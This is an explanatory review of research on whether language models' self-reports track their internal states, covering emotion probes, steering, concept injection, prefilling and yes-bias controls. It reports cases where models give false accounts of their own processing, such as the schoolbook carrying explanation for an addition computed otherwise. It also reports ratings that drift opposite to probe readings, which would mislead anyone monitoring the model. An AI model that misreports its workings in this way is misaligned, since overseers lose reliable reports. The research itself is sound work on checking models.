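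Each layer yields its own direction, so Martorell and Bianchi had to choose one. They wrote 20 short texts for each end of each scale, such as "I feel light and excited about today", and kept them out of the training set. They then picked the layer whose direction best separated the two groups, in most cases searching only the middle 60% of layers. They measured separation with Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the spread within the groups. It ranged from 1.5 to 6.3 across the 32 probes (four concepts in eight models). These values are somewhat inflated, as the researchers acknowledge, because they used the same texts to choose the layer.

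A direction that separates the examples well doesn't necessarily measure the concept. For instance, the system prompt for boredom told the model to keep its responses minimal, so a probe built from those responses may partly measure how much detail a response contains.

### Checking the probe without using the ratings

Evidence that a probe works must come from something other than the self-reports. If researchers keep only the probes that agree with the ratings, the ratings will look accurate. An earlier version of Martorell and Bianchi's paper had this problem. It tested probes by *steering*, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activations. In two combinations of model and concept, steering moved the rating the wrong way. The paper excluded both, then reported that introspection improved with model size among the remaining combinations.

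The final version has an outside model judge the effect of steering instead. For 20 messages per model, the researchers generated two responses, one steered towards each end of the scale. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the two in random order and picked the one that sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. Its choice matched the steering in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the probe, with a median of 82%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

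That test used single exchanges, so the researchers ran another one inside the long conversations they wanted to study. They added an instruction such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible" to a user's message, had the model write a new response, then deleted the instruction and measured the activations on the response alone. Responses written under opposite instructions differed in the expected direction for all 32 probes, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the interest probe in Qwen 7B.

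Some of the later measurements come from a single token rather than a whole response, so the researchers checked whether the score at the token that opens a response matched the score over the response itself. The match was only moderate, with median correlations between 0.32 and 0.45 for the four concepts, and three probes failed the check. The probes work, some better than others, but nobody should expect even an honest and well-informed report to agree with them perfectly.

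### What the ratings followed

Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. The researchers had written 40 of the topics to bring out one end of a concept, such as sadness. At every turn, they asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. They calculated each rating by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A model that puts 60% on "7" and 40% on "8" gets a rating of 7.4. They did not use the digit the model wrote, because models tend to repeat the same one. In the earlier version, the written digits took on average only 1.1 to 3.9 different values out of ten, depending on the concept.

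They took the probe score at several points. One was the model's last response before the rating question, averaged over its tokens. Another was the token just after the question, where the model is about to answer. A third was the first token of the next response in the ordinary conversation, which never contained the rating question. The table shows averages over the eight models. An association of 0.11 means that a probe score one SD higher goes with a rating 0.11 SD higher, once the general trend over the conversation is removed.

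| | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating over ten turns (points) | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
| Change in probe score over ten turns (SD) | −0.63 | −0.51 | −0.33 | +0.64 |
| Association before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Association after the question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Association at the next response | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

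Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their own happiness, interest and focus rose, while the probe readings for all three fell. Someone using the ratings to monitor a long conversation would have got the direction of change wrong for three of the four concepts.

With the trend removed, ratings and probe scores were only weakly correlated. Before the question, the association was positive and significant for 13 of the 32 probes, and in those cases the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the rating. After the question, it was positive and significant for 19, and the probe explained 13.6%. Including only the significant cases inflates both percentages, which fall to 1.0% and 8.4% over all 32 probes. Explaining 1% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

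Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe score just after the question with the score at the opening of the next ordinary response, and found that the question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 SD. On average, the shift was towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. A question about the length of the response had much the same effect, and one about the user's state produced a median shift of 2.8 SD, so the result doesn't show that the models dislike being asked how they feel. The researchers describe the shift as a displacement of the state. However, none of the validation tests examined a token that follows a rating question, so text about a numerical scale could also affect the probe score for reasons unrelated to mood.

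The question scrambled the order of the conversations' scores, and most of what distinguished one conversation from another was gone by the time the model answered. A shift of the same size everywhere would have done little harm, because the happier conversations would still have had higher scores. Scores at the opening tokens of two successive responses had correlations of 0.41 to 0.58 for the four concepts. Between the token after the question and the opening of the next response, the correlations were only 0.00 to 0.17.

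The rating's agreement with the probe after the question is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model is about to write a digit and its activations have to carry information about which one. Steering experiments in LLaMA 3B support this. When the researchers steered only the conversation before the question, the probe score on the last response moved by 9 to 16 SD, but the rating hardly changed, except for focus, where it moved by 29% of the effect of steering throughout. When they steered only from the question onwards, they got 68% to 104% of that effect. By the definition of grounding, this model's ratings are therefore partly grounded, but mostly in a state that arises while it reads the question.

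Each rating also had little to do with its own concept. The researchers compared every rating with all four probes, and it followed its own concept's probe most closely in only 9 of 32 cases, while picking a probe at random would give 8. The ratings changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. Perhaps the models express a general impression of how positive the conversation is, whatever the question. This guess would explain both results.

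### The earlier version reached the opposite conclusion

The results of this paper changed substantially between versions, so anyone citing it should check which one they have. The earlier version concluded that small models have a meaningful capacity for introspection, which can grow with size. It concentrated on LLaMA 3B and 40 conversations. The correlations between ratings and probe scores taken before the question ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, the probe explained 90% of the variance in wellbeing ratings and 93% in interest ratings. In the final version, the associations for that model are 0.07 and 0.11, and introspection does not improve with size between 1 and 27 billion parameters.

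It is hard to tell what caused so large a change. The final version has more models and conversations, a different formula for the probes and a stricter statistical model that removes the trend over turns. The trend matters because two quantities that both drift during a conversation will correlate even if neither depends on the other. But drift can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier version also found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 within the first turn, before any drift. In the final version, correlations within a turn averaged about 0.1 over all the models. The final result deserves more weight because its probes passed tests independent of the ratings. Still, the finding reversed when the same researchers changed their methods, so it is sensitive to those methods, and another group using other probes might find something in between.

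### When to take the measurement

For most purposes, the moment when the model answers is the wrong time to read the probe, though it is the obvious choice. An evaluator who read it then in Martorell and Bianchi's models would find a reasonably strong association between the readings and the ratings, and might conclude that the ratings reflect the model's state during the conversation.

A better procedure is for the evaluator to record the activations at the end of the last ordinary response, then add the question in a copy of the conversation. The evaluator discards the copy afterwards so that the question can't affect later turns. Comparing these activations with a second recording, made after the question, shows how much the question changed the state being measured. Doing the same with a neutral question, such as one about length, shows how much of that change any question would cause.

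A mismatch in time explains only a little of the low association between the model's report and its state before the question. "How do you feel now?" is about the present, so the model could be right to report its state after reading the question, and the low association would not be a failure. Martorell and Bianchi tested this by asking how the model had felt while writing its last response. The association with the earlier state rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for three concepts, didn't rise significantly for wellbeing, and never exceeded 0.11.

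Martorell and Bianchi cite Kassam and Mendes, who found that asking people to report an emotion can also change their physiological response to it. This problem may not affect every kind of self-report. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Kumaran and colleagues found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it answers a question and keeps it until someone asks. If so, stated confidence may depend on the earlier state in a way that these ratings don't, and evaluators should measure each kind of report separately.

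### Ratings in welfare assessments

The same problem affects assessments of whether a model's situation might be bad for it, which naturally start by asking the model to rate its wellbeing. Perez and Long proposed in 2023 that such assessments check self-reports against internal measures, and Martorell and Bianchi present their work as a partial response. Their results suggest that a wellbeing rating from a model with up to 27 billion parameters is a poor guide to its internal state a moment earlier. Larger commercial models may do better, but Martorell and Bianchi found no trend with size that would justify assuming so.

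Martorell and Bianchi report that Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion probes tracking the emotions of any character in a text, not just the model's own. If a user describes a bereavement and the wellbeing score drops, the probe may be registering the user's grief. An assessor could test this with conversations in which the user is miserable but the system prompt makes the model cheerful, and the reverse. Without a test like this, a low rating and a low probe score might agree only because both reflect a sad conversation.

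According to Martorell and Bianchi's summary, Kaiser and Enderby found that models deny being sentient and that classifiers trained on the models' activations give no clear evidence that the denials are untruthful. This is evidence about whether the models are lying, but not about whether the denials are correct, since a model can be sincerely wrong.

### When the input alone gives the answer away

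Martorell and Bianchi asked about states with ordinary names, but researchers can also turn the activations themselves into labels and test whether the model can predict them. Ji-An and colleagues did this in 2025 with one-sentence descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They ran the sentences through a model, scored the activations along one direction and divided the sentences into two groups by score. The direction came either from a probe for ethical violations or from a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. They then gave the model example sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it can monitor its own activations.

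The labels are computed from activations that depend on the sentence, so the sentence itself can give clues to the label. If sentences about cruelty mostly get the same label, the model can learn that pattern from the examples, just as an outside observer could. Singh and colleagues tested how well labels can be predicted without the model's computations. They trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer runs. For labels based on principal components, the classifiers matched or beat the model's own predictions.

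For the ethics probe, the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before training, so the probe found an arbitrary direction in the model's activations. That direction still gives every sentence a definite score, which a model that could consult its activations could in principle predict. But accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the larger group. Models may have access only to the directions they use, and not to arbitrary ones. If so, a test of introspection has to use a direction that the model uses but that can't be guessed from the text, and such directions may be hard to find.

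Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who studied conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's layers represented each answer, sorted the results into three classes and asked the model to predict the class. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Classifiers that received only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome", with no hint that the prompt contained an error, scored 50% and 55%. The gap was larger for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 48% and 42% against the classifiers' 57% and 50%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up simple properties such as how common a name is.

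This removes the reason for thinking that the models used anything besides the text, though it doesn't prove that they used only the text. A classifier on the input is in effect another outside observer and takes little compute, so any study with labels derived from activations should include one. Martorell and Bianchi's study would have needed one too if the ratings had tracked the state before the question, because a reader of the transcript might have guessed that state equally well.

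Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations along a chosen direction. But if the direction separates kind sentences from cruel ones, a model can succeed by writing something kind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by having the model write a fixed sentence up to 50 times. After each attempt, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which a probe computed from its activations, but it was not told what the score measured. Because the words stayed the same, the model could raise the score only by changing its activations.

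The score rewarded activations that the probe read as positive in one condition, rewarded negative ones in another, and was random in a third. For film-review sentences at the middle layer, the probe's reading became more positive over the turns in all three conditions, even the one that rewarded negative activations. Without the other two conditions, the first would have looked like successful control of the activations. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, so the feedback was noisy, and a model with a weak ability to control its activations might have failed to learn from it.

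### Reports in the model's own words

Free descriptions are harder to score than numbers because somebody has to decide which measurement corresponds to which word. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) had models make 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing in a single response and invent words for what they found. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, the model used "loop" and related words more in runs where the size of its activations changed little from one token to the next (a correlation of 0.44). There was no such correlation when the model used the same words to describe things like roller coasters.

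The evidence is weak. Dadfar counted the words after the fact and defined at least six activation measures to compare them with. Five words and six measures make 30 pairings, and at least one result this strong (p = 0.002) would appear by chance among 30 unrelated pairings about 6% of the time. In Qwen, different words went with different measures, so the Qwen results did not confirm a prediction from the first model. Repetition could also explain the result. A model that starts repeating itself will probably have steadier activations, and it may write about loops because the repetition is visible in its own text, where any other reader could also see it. A stronger test would fix the pairing of word and measure in advance and compare the model with an outside reader of the transcript.

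### References drawn from the mechanism

The most detailed kind of reference point is an account of how the model computed a particular answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) produced several in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation, traced which internal features influenced which others, and tested their accounts by altering those features in the real model.

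In one example, the model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the rough size of the total, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which it had not used.

The model's answer is partly defensible, because "How did you get that?" often asks for a justification, and the school method is a good one. An evaluator who wants a claim about the model's processing should ask for it unambiguously. Even so, the example shows why a prompt edit or a probe may not be enough to check such a claim. Changing the digits changes the answer under either method, and a probe might well find the correct total without revealing how the model arrived at it. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation itself, but said that understanding even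 a short prompt took a few hours and that their method captured only part of the computation.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn to give such accounts themselves. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers, then fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of examples. The models learned to describe what an internal feature represents, how changing internal activations would affect the output, and which parts of the input had influenced it. These skills extended to some extent to cases outside the training data. A model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it, even when the other model was more capable.

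This looks like privileged access, but as with Binder's experiment, a nearly identical model would be a fairer comparison than a less similar one. The models were also trained to match the output of other interpretability methods, so a model that learned to do this accurately will repeat those methods' errors. An evaluator who relies on such a model should keep running the original measurements on a sample of cases and test some of its explanations by changing the activations directly.

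## Changing the activations and asking the model what changed

When a model's ratings disagree with a probe, either one could be wrong. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem because the evaluator sets the internal state that the model is asked about. Comparing the model's reports with and without the change also tests whether the reports are grounded in that state.

An intervention can also leave the visible text unchanged, which removes the clues that Singh and colleagues' classifiers used. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, altered the activations at one position in a text without changing its words. The correct report was the altered position, or "none" if nothing had been altered, and nobody could have worked out the correct report from the text alone.

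### How concept injection works

In *concept injection*, an experimenter adds a vector representing a known concept to a model's activations, then asks the model what it notices. Lindsey developed the procedure on Claude models.

The experimenter first derives the vector. To get one for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average of the same recording for 100 other words, such as "gondolas" and "patience":

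v = activations("bread") − average activations(other words)

Whatever these requests have in common cancels out, and the remainder should mostly reflect bread. It may carry other meanings too, so it needs a check. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added their vector for cats while the model was writing freely and confirmed that the model started to write about cats.

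The experimenter next chooses a layer and a strength, α. While the model processes the chosen tokens, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

h + αv

and the later layers continue from the altered numbers. Suppose activations contained only two numbers, with (5, 1) for "bread" and an average of (2, 3) for the other words. Then v is (3, −2), and at a strength of 2, activations of (1, 4) become (7, 0).

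Strengths from different studies aren't comparable. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) scaled every vector to length 1, so the strength α was the size of the whole change. If a vector keeps its original length, the size of the change is α times that length. Models also differ in how large a change they tolerate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 10 for a Qwen model of almost the same size.

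In Lindsey's prompt, a researcher told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. The prompt ended, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection began at the line break before this question and continued while the model wrote its reply. Sham trials used the same prompt without injecting a vector.

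Because the prompt asks two questions, the replies need more than one score. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines four:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Claims to detect something, on injection trials |
| False-alarm rate | Claims to detect something, on sham trials |
| Detection and naming | Claims that also name the right concept, on injection trials |
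| Forced naming | Right names on injection trials when the experimenter has already written the start of the reply, up to "The thought is about" |

Forced naming shows whether a model can name a concept when it might otherwise have denied detecting anything. On its own, it is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the vector can supply the word by itself, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Models also often claim a detection without naming the right concept. When the same researchers tested the open-weight model Gemma3-27B at a strength of 2, it claimed a detection on 10.8% of injection trials and no sham trials. It both claimed a detection and named the right concept on only 4.6% of injection trials.

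### Too weak, too strong and too late

At low strengths, models usually say that they detect nothing. The change may be too small to notice, although Lindsey found that models missed some concepts at strengths where they detected others. Sometimes a model denies detecting anything even though the vector visibly affects its words. After an injection of "ocean", for example, a model denied detecting an injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

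At high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's response. An injection of "dust" led the model to describe a speck of dust as if it could see one, and after "vegetables" it wrote about vegetables being good for it instead of answering the question. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, calls the usable range between too weak and too strong a "sweet spot". In Lindsey's experiments, this range was around strengths of 2 and 4, though it varied between concepts.

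The layer also matters, because when vectors were added in late layers, the model sometimes wrote the concept before it reported an injection. In one reply it denied detecting anything, compared its state of mind to "amphitheaters", noted that this was odd and changed its answer. By then it could infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if the model claimed a detection before it mentioned the concept or in the same sentence. Accepting both in the same sentence made the rule slightly lenient.

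An evaluator also has to decide how to count garbled replies. Lindsey counted them as failures, while *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, which covers more than 87,000 injection trials, excludes garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies from its detection rates. If 100 injections produce 40 garbled replies, 30 that claim a detection and 30 that deny one, the detection rate is 30% with the garbled replies counted as failures and 50% with them excluded. Either choice is defensible, but the gap widens as the injection strength increases, so an evaluator should report how many replies were unusable at each strength.

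Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results overstates the model's success rate. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination. A success rate of 20% in 50 trials has a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%, so the highest rate among many combinations is probably a little too high by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the settings with one set of concepts and measuring performance with another. The choice of concepts can also bias the rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often, so a short list of hand-picked concepts could produce almost any rate.

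### What Claude models detected

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, on vectors for 50 randomly selected words. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The models made no false alarms in 100 sham trials. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" but had some success with every category of word.

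The 20% includes only replies that both detected the injection and named the right concept, so it is stricter than an ordinary hit rate. To compare models, Lindsey subtracted the false-alarm rate, which includes every false claim of detection, whatever concept it names. Because successes had to name the right concept but false alarms could name any, the result may understate how well the models detected injections.

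Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes, using 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strength used in the main experiment, injections did not make "yes" more common.

The wording of the question mattered more. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept. In another version, Lindsey kept the original explanation but invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This removed a possible reason to claim a detection, since a model inclined to mention bread could now do so after saying no. The success rate was 18%, close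 to the original success rate of 20%, so a tendency to mention the concept doesn't seem to explain the main result. Because these were new trials, the similar rate also suggests that the original result was not mostly luck.

Lindsey also injected random vectors and reversed concept vectors. These have no correct name, so only detection could be scored, as with Ferrara's unlabelled changes. Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 in 100 random vectors, even when Lindsey scaled them to the length of a concept vector at strength 8. It noticed reversed vectors about as often as ordinary concept vectors. The names it gave for both kinds, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up.

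### Which parts of a reply the experiment verifies

A successful reply usually contains much more than a claim of detection and the concept's name. When researchers injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 claimed to detect an injected thought about constellations. It added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly, as if someone had switched the concept on, and that the thought felt artificial because nothing in the conversation was about stars.

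The injection verifies only the model's claims that something was added and that it concerned constellations. The model may have named Orion and the Big Dipper because of the vector, but any writer who had just mentioned constellations might name them next. The comparison with a switch may only repeat the prompt, which had already described thoughts being put into the model's mind. The transcript confirms that the conversation contained nothing about stars, but not that the model used this fact to detect the injection. Other replies described emotional reactions to the injected concept, which Lindsey says the experiment wasn't designed to test.

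To check one of these details, an evaluator would have to vary it. For example, if a model calls strong injections "intense", the evaluator could inject the same concept at several strengths and see whether the model's intensity ratings rise with α.

### Injected thoughts, prefilled words and requests to think

In a second experiment, Lindsey tested whether models confuse an injected concept with text they have read. The model received an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, while the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", was injected on the sentence's tokens. In separate trials, Lindsey asked the model what word it thought of when it read the sentence, and asked it to repeat the sentence. A second model matched each reply to the first question with the closest of ten words, so chance was 10%. The repeated sentence had to match the original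 exactly.

All the models answered both questions correctly at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best. This shows that the models could still read the text despite the injection. But the question about a word doesn't require the model to notice anything unusual, because an injection that makes "bread" a more likely output is enough to produce the answer. The result also depended on the prompt's wording, since removing "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse. Lindsey presents the experiment only as proof that the ability exists.

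The third experiment used *prefilling*, in which a user or developer writes the model's reply and the model continues as if the words were its own. Lindsey asked for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, then prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread" after the sentence about the crooked painting. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with the bread vector active on the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. This time, Opus 4.1 often said it had meant the word. In one reply, it gave as its reason a short story in which bread followed the line about the painting.

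One control injected a different word's vector to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In another, injecting the matching vector after the prefilled word did not make the model accept the word. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations, and not just the text, when it judges whether it meant to say something. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other models. In Opus 4.1, injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this difference as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

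The prefilling experiment also shows that a self-report can be grounded without being accurate. Lindsey had chosen the word in every trial, so "I meant to say it" was false with or without the injection. The model's answer depended on an internal state, as grounding requires, but the injection made the answer wrong by adding misleading evidence to that state.

In the last experiment, Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as aquariums. Lindsey then measured the *cosine similarity* between the model's activations and the concept's vector, which is higher the more closely the two point in the same direction. In every model, the similarity was above the baseline set by unrelated words when the model was told to think about the concept, and higher than when it was told not to. In most models, it was above the baseline even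 when the model was told not to think about the concept. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the direct instruction. In Opus 4.1, the similarity fell back to the baseline by the last layer, so the concept was present without affecting what the model wrote.

This experiment checks whether a model follows an instruction about its activations, and it doesn't involve a self-report. The prompt also names the concept, so the model can carry it from the prompt into the activations at later tokens. In Aoki and colleagues' feedback experiment, the prompt didn't name the concept, and the models showed little control over their activations.

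### Removing the vector before asking

In the main experiment on injected thoughts, the vector stays active while the model answers, so it could affect the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed that possibility by using the model's *KV cache* (key-value cache), which stores intermediate results for every token the model processes so that later tokens can use them.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They added a concept vector to layers 21–42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply, and saved the resulting cache. They then switched the vector off and added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. Because the reply was fixed, the model had written nothing under the vector's influence that it could draw conclusions from, so any information about the injection had to come from the cache.

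The researchers started the answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the model would continue with "yes", rather than sampling replies. With a plain explanation of the experiment, the average probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier computations. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection (39.2% in an earlier version of the paper), but only to 0.8% without one. The model could already use the information, but almost never did without this background in the prompt.

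The document had very different effects on other models. The table shows balanced accuracy for the same question, where chance is 50%.

| Model | No document | With the document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |

Llama's accuracy fell because it began to answer yes to almost everything, with a false-alarm rate of 97%. A document that tells a model it can introspect may just make it more likely to claim that it has, so every new prompt needs its own sham trials. Any document helped Qwen2.5-72B, including filler text and a piece about gardening, so the improvement there may not have come from accurate information.

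The smaller Qwen model also did better, at 68–84%, when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without saying what they had done. But this vaguer question may be easier because a model could answer it from the concept's continuing effect on its processing, without registering that anyone had interfered.

To test naming, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked which one they had injected. With the background document, "programming" got 99.7% of the probability when it was the right answer, but it averaged 43% across all the injected concepts. "Love" got only 38.9% when it was right but averaged 4.8%, so an answer of "love" was better evidence of what had been injected. "Cats" and "bread" almost never came up, even when they were correct. These figures come from a layer near the end of the model, and the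 signal was weaker in its final answers. They show that information about the concept survived in the model, but the researchers accept that this isn't the same as the model recognising it.

### Artificial and natural states

An evaluator usually wants to know whether a model's reports about states that arise in ordinary use are true, not whether it can detect an injected vector. In *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post about the stored-context experiment, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that a model that can detect injected concepts can presumably access its naturally occurring activations too.

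The argument is reasonable about the basic mechanism. A successful injection experiment shows that a change in the activations can affect the report without passing through the visible text, and that route need not be specific to injected vectors. But Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections with a mechanism that responds when activations don't fit the context. Natural activations usually do fit. If a model has just read a bread recipe, a representation of bread is expected, and an anomaly detector wouldn't respond to it. A model could therefore be good at noticing injected concepts and still be unable to describe its normal ones.

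Injected changes also differ in size from ordinary ones. If Lindsey's injection strengths multiply the original difference between "bread" and the other words, as the description suggests, then a strength of 1 is about the shift that a request to talk about bread would cause. The best results came at two to four times that. Injection experiments could also underestimate how well models report their ordinary states, because models never encounter injections in training and may be better at reporting states they have had reason to track.

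Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested a state closer to a natural one. They had a version of their Qwen model that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned process the first part of the conversation, with no added vector. They then gave its cache to the original model and asked the usual questions. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of only 0.8 percentage points on questions about introspection, and by 11.9 points on unrelated questions with no clear answer, such as whether a calzone is a pizza. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and don't count the result as detection. Success at detecting injected concepts such as "love" or "programming" may therefore not extend to the states that matter for safety. Pain may be another example. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour, but the model reported it hardly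 more often than in matched controls.

The prefilling experiment is better evidence about natural conditions than the others, because people do prefill Claude's replies and Claude disowns out-of-place words without any injection. The intervention only revealed what that judgment depends on. Anthropic concludes that the model probably uses similar mechanisms in natural conditions. This seems fair for judgments about prefilled words, but the different layers involved are a reason not to extend the conclusion to other self-reports.

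Evaluators can design other experiments in the same way, starting from a state that arose on its own. For example, if a model says it is unsure of an answer, an evaluator could find a direction in the activations that separates confident answers from unsure ones, weaken or strengthen it on that question, and see whether the stated confidence changes. Keeping the change within the range seen on ordinary questions would avoid the problem of unnatural strength. Martorell and Bianchi ran this kind of test when they applied steering before the rating question, though they used larger changes.

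## Ruling out other explanations when a model detects a change

A model that answers "yes" on injection trials and "no" on sham trials can tell the two apart, but it may do so without reporting on its internal state. Sham trials expose a model that always says "yes", but the injection itself may make that word more likely, and sham trials can't rule this out because they contain no injection. They also don't show whether the model detected the injected concept, an altered state, or just something odd about the trial. Each of these possibilities needs its own control.

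### A general push towards "yes"

An injection disturbs everything the later layers compute, including the choice between "yes" and "no". Researchers such as Lindsey test for this with *control questions* whose correct answer is "no", such as whether the Earth is flat.

Counting answers can miss the effect. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token a raw score, called a *logit*, and the difference between two logits sets the odds between the two tokens:

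P(yes) / P(no) = e^(logit(yes) − logit(no))

Suppose an injection adds 6 to the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" on every question. If the difference starts at −4 on the detection question, the probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 88%. If it starts at −10 on the control question about the Earth, the probability rises from 0.005% to 2%. The model would seem to detect the injection and still get the control question right, although the injection shifted both logit differences equally. Lindsey's control counted "yes" answers, so it could have missed a uniform shift toward "yes".

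*Detecting the Disturbance* compared the logits for "yes" and "no" in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either a control question or whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit was −3.96 on the detection question. A strong injection at the first layer raised this difference by an average of 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. After correcting for the model's initial preference for "no", the researchers had scored that strong injection at 97.3% detection accuracy, but none of this accuracy was evidence of introspection because the answers to the control questions shifted about as much.

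A blog post, *Introspection or confusion?*, describes the same pattern in a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters, using the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". The post's explanation is that noise moves the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits towards zero, so a model that was sure of "no" becomes less sure, whatever the question. Control questions whose correct answer is "yes" could test this, because noise should then make "no" more likely. A reader who repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 27B found some exceptions. For example, a vector for "logic" moved the detection question to "yes" while the control question stayed below its starting point. These results came from individual graphs, not a systematic test, but they suggest that a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain every detection in every model.

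A question about the Earth also has little in common with a question about injected thoughts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald used controls that kept more of the original prompt. They gave Qwen3-235B a similar story about a researcher who can inject thoughts, then asked whether it now felt as though it had hands, whether another model had received an injection, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

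At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about another model as often as about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers don't provide evidence of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on the layers where it said "yes" more often about itself. Even there, with an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of control trials and accepted the story about the cow in 16.3%. Its detection rate at that layer, averaged over all strengths, was 53.9%. Much of that rate could therefore come from a push towards "yes" specific to this kind of prompt, although none of the controls reached the rate for the real question. The gap between Qwen's answers about itself and about the other model may also be overstated at these layers, because they were chosen after seeing the results.

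### Asking where the change is

Another solution is to ask a question the model can't answer with "yes". After its negative result, *Detecting the Disturbance* gave the same Llama model two harder tasks. In one of them, the *localisation task*, the model saw ten sentences and had to say which one contained the injection. The researchers kept the sentences the same and moved the injection through all ten, so neither the content of a sentence nor a preference for certain positions could produce a high score. Accuracy reached 88% with an injection at layer 2, compared with 10% by chance.

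In the second task, two sentences received the same vector at different strengths, such as 7 and 3, and the model had to pick the sentence with the stronger injection. The researchers then swapped the strengths, which cancelled out any preference for the first or second sentence. Accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% by chance. So the model had usable information about the injections, even though its yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

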